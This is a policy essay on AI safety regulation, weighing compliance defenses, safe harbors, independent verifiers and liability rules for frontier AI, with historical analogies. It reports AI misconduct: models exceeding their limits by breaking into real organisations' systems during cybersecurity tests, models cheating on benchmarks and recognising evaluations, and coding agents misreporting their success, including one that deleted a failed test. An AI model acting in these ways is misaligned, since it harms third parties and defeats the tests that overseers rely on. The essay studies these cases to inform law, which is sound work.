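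If a safety rule allowed cheating in at most 10 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 would fail one version of this test and pass the other, even though the model and the task were the same. On the wider benchmark that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on average, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as often as the next best model. The work took a couple of days, and the post calls it very tentative.

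Better evidence, from inside OpenAI, suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents behaved in safety tests and in real use when they ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. A regulator relying on those tests would have overestimated how dangerous the models were.

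The gap seems to have arisen because the models guessed wrongly what the tests were for. It was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Performance improved a lot when they told it what the evaluation measured, and fell a lot when they gave it a false purpose. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, because the sentence added there came close to naming what the benchmark measured. Together, the two studies are a reason to suspect that a test score may be either too high or too low.

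The main legal difference from the Volkswagen case is intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized the emissions test, and the company hid it. AI models can develop the ability to recognize an evaluation as they become more capable, without anyone programming it. So a developer can run every required test honestly, report the scores accurately and still mislead the regulator.

That weakens a common safeguard in compliance defenses, the exception for companies that deceive the regulator. Suppose Larkfield's agent had recognized its biological-weapons test, refused every question, and later helped a customer who asked for the same thing in the middle of a long project. The exception would not apply, because Larkfield would not have lied or withheld anything.

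Under a residual duty of care, passing the test would not settle whether Larkfield was at fault. Developers now publish figures on evaluation awareness, so Larkfield could hardly claim that nobody knew a passing score might mislead. A jury could ask what else the company did to find out how the agent behaved when nothing suggested it was being tested. Larkfield might have a good answer, but it would not need one if fault depended only on breaching a safety rule.

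### Standards that leave the problem in place

A test can also mislead when a product behaves the same in use as it did in the test. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three American data security standards, which protect tax records, credit card payments and the electric grid. They found 148 problems that perfect compliance would leave in place or create.

Stevens and colleagues then asked experts at organizations that use the standards to check 49 of these problems. The experts confirmed that 36 were present in their own organizations and thought 10 more could plausibly occur elsewhere. They did not endorse the other three. When the researchers tried to report the problems to the standards' authors, they found no clear process for doing so. Some of those authors responded, but others were much harder to reach.

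Under the grid standard, a utility had up to 35 days to assess a new security update and another 35 days to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. It could therefore leave a known weakness open for 70 days and still pass its audit. The deadline was a reasonable way to stop utilities from ignoring updates for years, but it makes less sense as a definition of reasonable care when attackers can start using a weakness within days.

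In their audit, Stevens and colleagues read the standards literally, as checklists, and many of the 148 problems they found were minor. They did not compare organizations that follow the standards with those that don't, so the study is not evidence that the standards make anyone less secure. But it undermines the inference that a company was careful because it complied, and a complete compliance defense depends on that inference.

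AI developers have trouble choosing the right measure even for their own decisions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes how the company trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One had extra training in accepting legitimate limits, on tasks such as an impossible job where only stopping was rewarded. Anthropic left that training out of the other, partly because of weak evidence that the training made the model lazy.

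The version without the training scored slightly lower on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake and that leaving out the training probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually prone to misbehavior. In a later comparison on scenarios built to provoke self-serving reasoning, a version with more such training averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale where 1 is best, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

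The company drew a reasonable conclusion from a real safety test, and nobody gamed anything. But the test wasn't sensitive enough to the behavior that later mattered. If the law had required passing those tests, both versions might well have passed.

A victim's lawyer would certainly quote Anthropic's statement that it chose wrongly, but a decision can turn out to be wrong without having been careless.

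*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on popular safety benchmarks with measures of their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better. A developer could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by building more powerful models, even though greater power also makes some accidents worse.

### A bridge that met the design standards

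The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds, but they had treated wind as a steady sideways push, as engineers of large bridges normally did then. This wind made the slender roadway twist back and forth until it tore apart.

Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff (1941) investigated the collapse for the federal government and concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* that the bridge could safely withstand all the steady forces that designers usually considered. A stronger version of the existing requirement might not have saved the bridge, because the requirement dealt with a different danger from the one that destroyed it.

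A danger can be foreseeable even if no safety rule lists it. Wind had destroyed several lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but designers did not expect it to destroy one as large as the Tacoma bridge. That bridge had moved so much since it opened that people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie, and an engineer at the University of Washington was already studying a scale model and proposing remedies. Under breach-only fault, this danger would be treated the same as one nobody could have suspected.

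### AI accidents during safety testing

The incidents that led Anthropic to reexamine Mythos 5 also came by an unlisted route, and they happened during safety testing. Cybersecurity evaluations are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden data. Testers normally switch off the safeguards that would stop a customer from doing this, because they want to know what the model can do.

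In four incidents, Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. An outside company had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models then broke into real organizations' systems.

- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
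- **Opus 4.7** correctly recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** entered an outside system and stopped when it realized that the system was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
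- **An early version of Opus 4.6** also broke into outside systems, after it had been unable to abort its task.

At first Anthropic put most of the blame on the configuration. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), it said it thought the three incidents it then knew about were closer to operational failures, and that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers made that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

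Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with the same model, but it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often attacked in reconstructions of the test even where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

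Anthropic's routine checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved inside the permitted area. Yet, as at Tacoma, some warning signs existed before anyone listed the danger. Anthropic had reported milder examples of reckless actions and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, so it does not regard the behavior as new.

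Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal their actions. It considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has ordered a cyberattack and the safeguards are on. But in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low," citing uncertainty after the testing incidents.

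Suppose the security company sued Anthropic over its database, and the only relevant safety rule required developers to test their models' hacking abilities before release. Anthropic was obeying that rule when the damage occurred, so the security company would have no claim if fault required a breach, even though the danger came from the required test. Under ordinary negligence, the security company could argue that checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes little effort, and that Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The jury would still have to decide how much of the fault lay with the outside company that built the environment.

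### Adding the last accident to the list

The obvious response to an accident like this is to write a new test. Anthropic reconstructed several situations from the summer's incidents and tested its models on them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaved, which meant taking a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, in the capture-the-flag exercise, and trying to leave its closed working environment in the coding tasks. The last column covers a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

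| Model | Capture-the-flag exercise | Leaving a closed coding environment | Simplified Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models generally did better, which suggests developers can fix a problem once they know about it. But a model's results could vary widely between tests. Mythos 5 had a perfect score on the Hugging Face reconstruction and the worst score on the capture-the-flag exercise, though in both a model has an incentive to attack outsiders when it can't finish its task honestly. If a regulator had responded to the Hugging Face break-in by requiring only the test in the last column, Mythos 5 would have passed.

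These percentages probably overstate how often the models would cause harm in real use, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right when they concluded that these environments were fake, and in the capture-the-flag exercise, every run with a severely harmful action involved some belief of that kind. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of a problem, because the models give bad reasons for thinking their targets aren't real.

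After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Six days after publishing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded what it said about the limits of such results and explained how one of its tests relates to the model's training and to the break-in. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. That caution is sensible, but a statute that made a result of zero failures a complete defense would ignore it.

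### Pollution plans that worked for several years

Some rules about paperwork produce more than paperwork. From the late 1980s, several American states required factories that used toxic chemicals to write pollution-prevention plans. A factory had to study where it used the chemicals and how it might use or release less of them, then set its own goals. Most of these laws did not require the factory to carry out its plan. In Massachusetts, for example, a licensed planner must certify the plan, but the company can decide not to follow it.

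In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether factories acted on their plans or just filed them, using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws at different times, so Bennear could compare changes in those states with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 percent more than they otherwise would have, and they were more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source.

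The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then became undetectable. A plausible reason is that a factory's first serious review turns up leaking valves and wasted solvent, but by the fourth, little remains that is cheap to fix. Managers may also have begun to copy the previous plan.

The factories report the figures themselves, which is a weakness. Federal law requires a plant to report its releases of a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data. In a 2008 paper, Bennear estimated that such plants could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The figures are in pounds, so they also don't show whether a plant replaced one chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one. Even so, the study is the best evidence that a duty to plan can change what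 companies do, at least for a while.

### Whether AI safety frameworks change anything

The safety frameworks in the California and New York laws resemble these pollution plans, except that a developer must also follow the framework it writes. If the pollution laws are a guide, self-written frameworks may not be worthless.

Researchers have studied the contents of the frameworks more than their effects. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any systematic search for unknown risks. Such a search might have protected Larkfield's warehouse owner.

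*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their publicly disclosed conduct matched promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores rely on public disclosures, a company that guards its weights well but says little about it publicly would score badly. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

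Frameworks do seem to have mattered in some cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Its framework required these protections for models above a certain level of danger, and the company said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. Doubt led to more caution, as it should under such a plan. But Anthropic might have added the protections anyway, and it had written both the threshold and the rule about doubt.

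Other decisions are harder for an outsider to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on dangerous abilities and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one biology trial, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks the method usually gives good results, but wants to know what number would have changed the decision. A court deciding whether Anthropic had broken its own framework would also want that number.

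None of this is a study like Bennear's, which compared plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. Nearly all of the few companies that build the most advanced models publish frameworks, so there are hardly any companies without one to compare them with. There is also no agreed annual measure of harm from AI models yet, comparable to pounds of chemicals released.

### Why the pollution plans were harder to game

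The planning laws set no test, so an engineer had no way to pass one without reducing pollution. Factories also reported their releases every year, under a federal law that applied whether or not their state required a plan, so regulators and neighbors could track the number that the plan was supposed to change. Volkswagen, by contrast, faced a single laboratory procedure that it knew in advance, and for years hardly anyone measured its cars' emissions on the road.

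The firms also had different incentives to comply. A factory that stops wasting solvent buys less of it, so many of the improvements partly paid for themselves. Volkswagen would have had to sell cars that were less attractive to drivers. Firms are most tempted to game a test when safety makes a product worse for customers and the harm falls mostly on other people, as it does with nitrogen oxides.

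AI developers are sometimes in the factories' position and sometimes in Volkswagen's. Customers dislike an agent that deletes their files, so fixing that problem helps sales. But Anthropic's employees found Mythos 5 less usable in the version with more training in accepting limits. The people whose systems Mythos 5 entered were not its customers.

The AI equivalent of measuring exhaust on the road would be measuring how models behave in actual use, and some of this has begun. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluations and real use. Outside the companies, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 percent of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success.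 One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

A sample of that size can reveal common faults but may miss rare disasters. Even if 8,600 independent sessions contained no break-ins, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,900, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, an agent that handles a million jobs a day would cause hundreds of break-ins daily.

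Developers can search far more records than anyone else. After its first disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so even a company searching its own records carefully can overlook a break-in.

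## Writing the rule so that compliance requires safety

No legislature can write an AI safety rule that is impossible to game, but it can try to make honest safety work the easiest way to comply, and it can decide how much complying helps a company in court. The drafter must decide what the rule requires, who checks compliance, what legal protection a company gets for complying, how it can lose that protection, and who pays for accidents nobody foresaw. Legislators and advocates have written many drafts since 2024, which can be compared on each of these points.

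### Requiring a result, a process or a disclosure

A rule that requires a result might allow agents to break into other people's systems no more than once in a million jobs. The developer can choose how to meet that limit, but paperwork alone won't be enough. Someone also has to measure the rate. If we divide three by the number of trials, as before, Larkfield would need about three million test jobs without a break-in to show that its agent meets the limit, and the agent would have to behave in those tests as it does at work. Nobody can measure the rate of very rare disasters, such as a pandemic that starts with a model's help.

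The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced and Trahan alone has since revised, defines the required result by weighing benefits against risks. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains. That sounds like the ordinary test for reasonable care, but it can demand much less. Suppose Larkfield's next model has expected benefits of $20 million and an expected catastrophic harm of $10 million. Testing would cost $2 million and remove $6 million of that harm. Reasonable care requires the testing, because 2 < 6. The bill's definition does not, because the benefits outweigh the harm even without it:

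20 > 10.

The more useful a model is, the less safety work this definition requires. A drafter could fix that by requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But that is the negligence standard, so it would bring back the uncertainty that a rule is supposed to reduce.

A rule can instead require a process, such as looking for dangerous behavior and correcting it. The pollution plans that Bennear studied show that a required process can change what companies do even without a target. But most AI frameworks lack a systematic search for unknown risks. A rule could require one. Before release, outside testers would give the agent many ordinary jobs that the developer has not seen, and after release the developer would compare the results with records of real use. Using new tasks each time would stop a company from training its model on the answers. It would help less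 with evaluation awareness, since a model may recognize that it is being tested even when the tasks are unfamiliar.

Disclosure is the easiest duty to write and enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank, describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can satisfy a pure disclosure rule by admitting that it does very little about safety. The admission may still embarrass the company, help a regulator or give an injured person useful evidence. But it is weak support for a compliance defense, because a company can fully disclose a risk without reducing it.

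### Who writes the rule and who checks it

Developers know most about their models, but a company that writes its own framework has a reason to keep its promises vague. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards instead. They wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety."

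An agency has no product to sell, but it may lack staff and move slowly. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, therefore praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing private verifiers rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. Independent verifiers are outside bodies, usually licensed by the government, that check developers' safety practices. Fathom, an organization that promotes them, likewise argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged.

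The July bill shows how this could work. A would-be verifier gives a Commerce Department official a plan that explains which tests and measurements it will use, how it will make developers correct problems, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The official grants a license only after finding that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The verifier then assesses the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

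A verifier must lose its license if its plan is materially misleading, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It must also lose the license if a model it verified fails to meet the required level of safety, unless it shows that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to care about what happens after the assessment, but also a reason to recommend far too many fixes, much as a drug company protects itself by listing every conceivable side effect on a label.

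The harder problem is the auditor's financial incentive. The July bill also requires a broader group of large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. An auditor that depends on repeat business knows it may lose the client if it writes a harsh report.

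An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

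A legislature could copy this by charging developers a fee, having a regulator assign the verifier at random, and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. It would not work as well for AI, because few organizations can test a frontier model competently and the regulator would have little choice among them. The second team would also have a harder job than the one in Gujarat, which could measure emissions directly by putting a probe into a chimney. Still, the payment arrangement is probably the easiest part of a verification system to get right.

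Congress also has to decide whether injured people can sue a careless verifier. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a June 2026 draft required audits twice a year and gave verifiers a liability shield. A shield may persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it also removes one of the few penalties for approving a model too easily. It therefore makes most sense where the regulator can realistically revoke a verifier's license.

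Developers will soon have experience with outside checks anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Illinois's new law, SB 315, also requires independent audits.

### What compliance earns in court

A safe harbor is a statutory compliance defense for companies that meet listed conditions. In effect, the public gives up some claims for damages in exchange for the company doing something it might not otherwise have done. The table compares five texts. The RISE Act is a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, and SB 3444 is a 2026 Illinois bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published a proposal in 2025 for private regulation of frontier AI.

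| Text | What the company must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publish a description of the model and the main instructions that govern its behavior; tell professionals about its known limits | Immunity for the model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client |
| Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 | Discover its own violation, for example through adversarial testing | A defense against the state's attorney general |
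| Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024 | Follow the act's duties on documentation and disclosure | A presumption of reasonable care against the state's attorney general |
| Ball's proposal | Obtain certification from a licensed private body | Protection from tort suits over users' misuse of the model |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports | Immunity for certain disasters, unless the company caused them intentionally or recklessly |

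The defenses in the two state laws do very little harm to injured people, because neither would decide an ordinary negligence suit. Texas's statute mostly forbids developing AI for particular bad purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves, and Colorado's original act dealt with discrimination. Colorado's legislature has amended its act since 2024, so the original text is an example of drafting rather than a guide to current duties.

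The Texas defense has a feature worth copying. A company that finds its own violation by testing its system can use the discovery in its defense. In ordinary negligence law, that discovery would mostly help the plaintiff.

The RISE Act's protection applies only when a trained person stands between the model and the victim. If a model suggests the wrong dose, the doctor is supposed to notice, and the patient can still sue the doctor. In that respect the doctor is like the pilots of old aircraft, who took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The argument for this protection is weaker if the professional has no practical way to detect the error. The bill would not protect Larkfield, because no doctor or lawyer was supervising the agent when it broke into the warehouse's controls.

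Ball's trade requires more of the developer, since a certifying body would have to examine it first. If the government revoked the certifying body's license, the companies it had certified would lose their protection too, so they have a reason to want a competent certifier. The protection also covers only misuse by users. The grocery chain asked Larkfield's agent a lawful question, so the break-in was not a user's misuse and the warehouse owner could still sue. The victims of a terrorist who misused a model could not sue the developer, even though developers have a good deal of control over misuse through which requests a model refuses, how carefully they monitor accounts and whether they publish the weights.

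SB 3444 gives developers the most protection for the least work. It can shield them from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage, through means such as a chemical weapon or a model's own criminal conduct. A developer could therefore be immune if its carelessness contributed to 110 deaths, but would have to pay if it contributed to 90. The largest developers could pay $1 billion, which weakens the supporters' best argument, that liability for the very worst disasters deters little because nobody could pay for them. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

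A drafter can estimate whether a safe harbor is worthwhile by comparing the liability it removes with what it requires of the company. In the earlier example, Larkfield's tests removed $6 million in expected harm and its search for unnamed risks removed $8 million. If the safe harbor excuses the company from paying for all of that harm in return for a report that costs $100,000, the company loses its financial incentive to take either precaution, and the public gets only a report. If the safe harbor requires both the tests and a serious search, Larkfield will spend the $5 million and society gets the best result available. Someone must then judge whether the search was serious, and the safe harbor can't work well if that verifier judges badly.

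### The dispute over certainty

Developers want to know what the law expects of them before they release a model. Otherwise, a company that sells one model in fifty states may face fifty versions of reasonable care and learn what each requires only after an accident. Certainty also helps insurers set prices, and it matters most to small companies because one mistaken verdict could destroy them. A light-touch federal framework summarized by The Fulcrum reflects these concerns. Under it, Congress would set one national standard, avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits, and protect developers when third parties misuse their tools.

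Critics accept that companies need to know the rules, but object to companies choosing them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a weak rule is harder to fix if following it gives companies a strong legal defense, because those companies will lobby to keep it.

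The Trump administration has argued instead that lawsuits make new rules unnecessary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate." This position is coherent as long as lawsuits remain available. If Congress declined to write safety rules because liability was enough, and then limited liability to avoid excessive lawsuits, developers would face little pressure from either rules or lawsuits.

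Limiting the protection to the risks the rule covers would resolve some of the disagreement. Texas's older statute on product liability gives a manufacturer a presumption only for the risk that the federal standard governed. A similar AI law could give Larkfield strong protection against suits over biological weapons once it had passed an adequate test, but none against suits over break-ins. Larkfield would know this before release, but it would not know what a jury might expect it to do about break-ins, and no rule can specify that until somebody has thought about them.

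### What cancels the protection

A safe harbor with no exceptions would protect a company that lied to obtain it, so concealment is the most common exception. Michigan's experience shows that drafters must also say who decides whether a company concealed anything. A statute could leave that decision to the judge or jury in the victim's case, and because of *Buckman*, a federal law should say so expressly.

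Many drafts also withdraw protection from reckless companies. NBC News reports that the RISE Act would give no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and SB 3444 has a similar exception. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and consciously ignoring it. Larkfield's failure to run a $200,000 test may have been careless, but it was hardly reckless unless someone at the company had seen the agent break into things. The exception can therefore reward companies for not looking for dangers, since they can't consciously ignore a risk they don't know about.

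An exception for known hazards has the same weakness, though it would have helped Vioxx patients. A drafter can reduce the problem by extending the exception to hazards the company should have discovered, and by giving a company that finds a fault time to fix it. The law could also bar the use of search records against a company that promptly fixed what it found. In the earlier example, that would lower the chance of liability needed to make Larkfield search, from about 56 percent to 37.5 percent.

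The RISE Act requires a developer to update its published documents within 30 days of discovering an important new failure. The developer must describe the failure but doesn't have to correct it. A description may be enough for a doctor, who can stop relying on the model for that purpose, but it doesn't help a warehouse owner who has never heard of the product. For agents that can harm strangers, the law should make the company fix the fault or restrict the agent, and then show that the measure worked.

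Tests can also go out of date. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defense to some data breach suits if their security program follows a recognized framework. When the framework's publisher revises it, the company has one year to adopt the revision. That is a sensible way to keep the defense current, but a year is a long time in AI. The July FRONTIER Act required officials to review their minimum requirements for frameworks at least annually and to revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete, but someone would still have to notice that they had. A simpler method is to give every certificate an expiry date, and to end it early if the developer substantially changes the model or reports a serious incident of a kind the tests did not cover.

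### A general duty for unlisted accidents

These exceptions help when a company behaved badly or a test stopped working. Larkfield did nothing dishonest, and its two tests worked. To give the warehouse owner a claim, the drafter has to include a basis for liability that doesn't depend on the list.

The simplest provision is a clause preserving the residual duty of care. The California and New York laws do this in effect by preserving claims under other law. Congress could also create such a duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A narrower bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should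 be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a court would still have to decide what was reasonable.

A residual duty covers every kind of accident, but the injured person has to prove what the developer should have done. The warehouse owner must find experts who can explain how a careful company tests agents, and obtain records that Larkfield would rather not hand over.

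### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts have long helped injured people who cannot tell what went wrong. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and struck a man. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done, but the judges reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. American product law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road, the driver need not identify the faulty part, only show that such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and that this one did not result solely from other causes.

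Ramakrishnan would adapt this to AI negligence by letting jurors infer from a model's egregious behavior that its developer was careless. The warehouse owner would show that the agent broke into a control system during an ordinary office job and that nobody had told it to. Larkfield could answer by showing how it had searched for such behavior and why it missed this case.

That improves the incentives by raising the chance of liability for accidents nobody listed. In the earlier example, a rise from 30 to 50 percent was enough to make Larkfield search. It also makes search records more valuable to the company, since a developer that never searched would have nothing to show the jury.

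The objection is that nobody yet knows how often careful developers produce models that misbehave badly. Jurors know from experience that barrels rarely fall unless someone was careless, but they have no such experience with AI models. In Anthropic's reconstructions of the summer's incidents, models from a single company took severely harmful actions at rates ranging from 12 to 82 percent of runs of one exercise. If every developer's models sometimes break into things, a break-in may reflect the state of the science more than one company's lack of care. Larkfield could then argue that the inference is false. The reply would be that a company that can't prevent such behavior shouldn't release an agent with access to other people's networks, which moves the dispute from testing to the decision to release.

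Versions of the doctrine have appeared in legislation. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let a claimant show a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, without identifying a specific fault. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts must presume a defect when an "obvious malfunction" causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use. That presumption would not help the warehouse owner, because the directive does not cover damage to property used only for business.

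### Paying regardless of care

Strict liability avoids the question of care. Weil, who proposes it for advanced AI, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave its victims with nobody to sue, as Stanciuc reports. In cases like Larkfield's, that is most likely if the warehouse owner can't show that anyone was careless.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove fault. Such harm includes the deaths of 100 or more people, either in one event or through the cumulative operation of a developer's models. SB 3444 would instead give immunity for harm on roughly that scale. In its one-page case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and storing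 explosives, which remain dangerous however careful the operator is. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

The bill would not help the warehouse owner, because the loss was too small. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, might help, because it lists factors for deciding when a frontier model is defective. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in a summary that the companion bill would also cancel contracts in which a developer shifts its liability onto other businesses. This matters for any rule of fault, because if Larkfield's standard contract made the grocery chain pay for everything the agent did, much of the pressure on Larkfield would disappear.

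Under strict liability, passing a test earns nothing in court, so the lawsuit gives no encouragement to checkbox compliance. The disadvantage is that the developer also pays for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. In the earlier example, Larkfield expected to earn $6.5 million before paying for safety, spent $5 million on both precautions and left $8 million of harm. Strict liability would turn its profit into a loss:

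6.5 − 5 − 8 = −6.5.

It would cancel a model that was worth $13.5 million to society. Larkfield might avoid this by charging its users more, because they were gaining $20 million beyond what they paid, but a developer that gives its model away can't do that.

Strict liability also does little about disasters too large for a company to pay for. Weil's answer is to require insurance and to add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose an agent's tendency to break into computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, which nobody could collect after the disaster. Suppose the same tendency has a 10 percent chance of causing a small break-in. Charging $1 billion in punitive damages after the small break-in would make the company face the right cost in advance:

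0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million.

The idea is clever because it collects the money while the company can still pay. But a court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and two experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The award would also be 200 times the warehouse owner's $5 million loss. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above single-digit multiples of the actual damage will be constitutional, so the plan would face a serious challenge.

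### The federal proposals of late 2026

Members of Congress have combined these choices in several ways. The table covers three bills on frontier AI and a draft on liability, the CLAIM Act. The last column applies each proposal to Larkfield's break-in.

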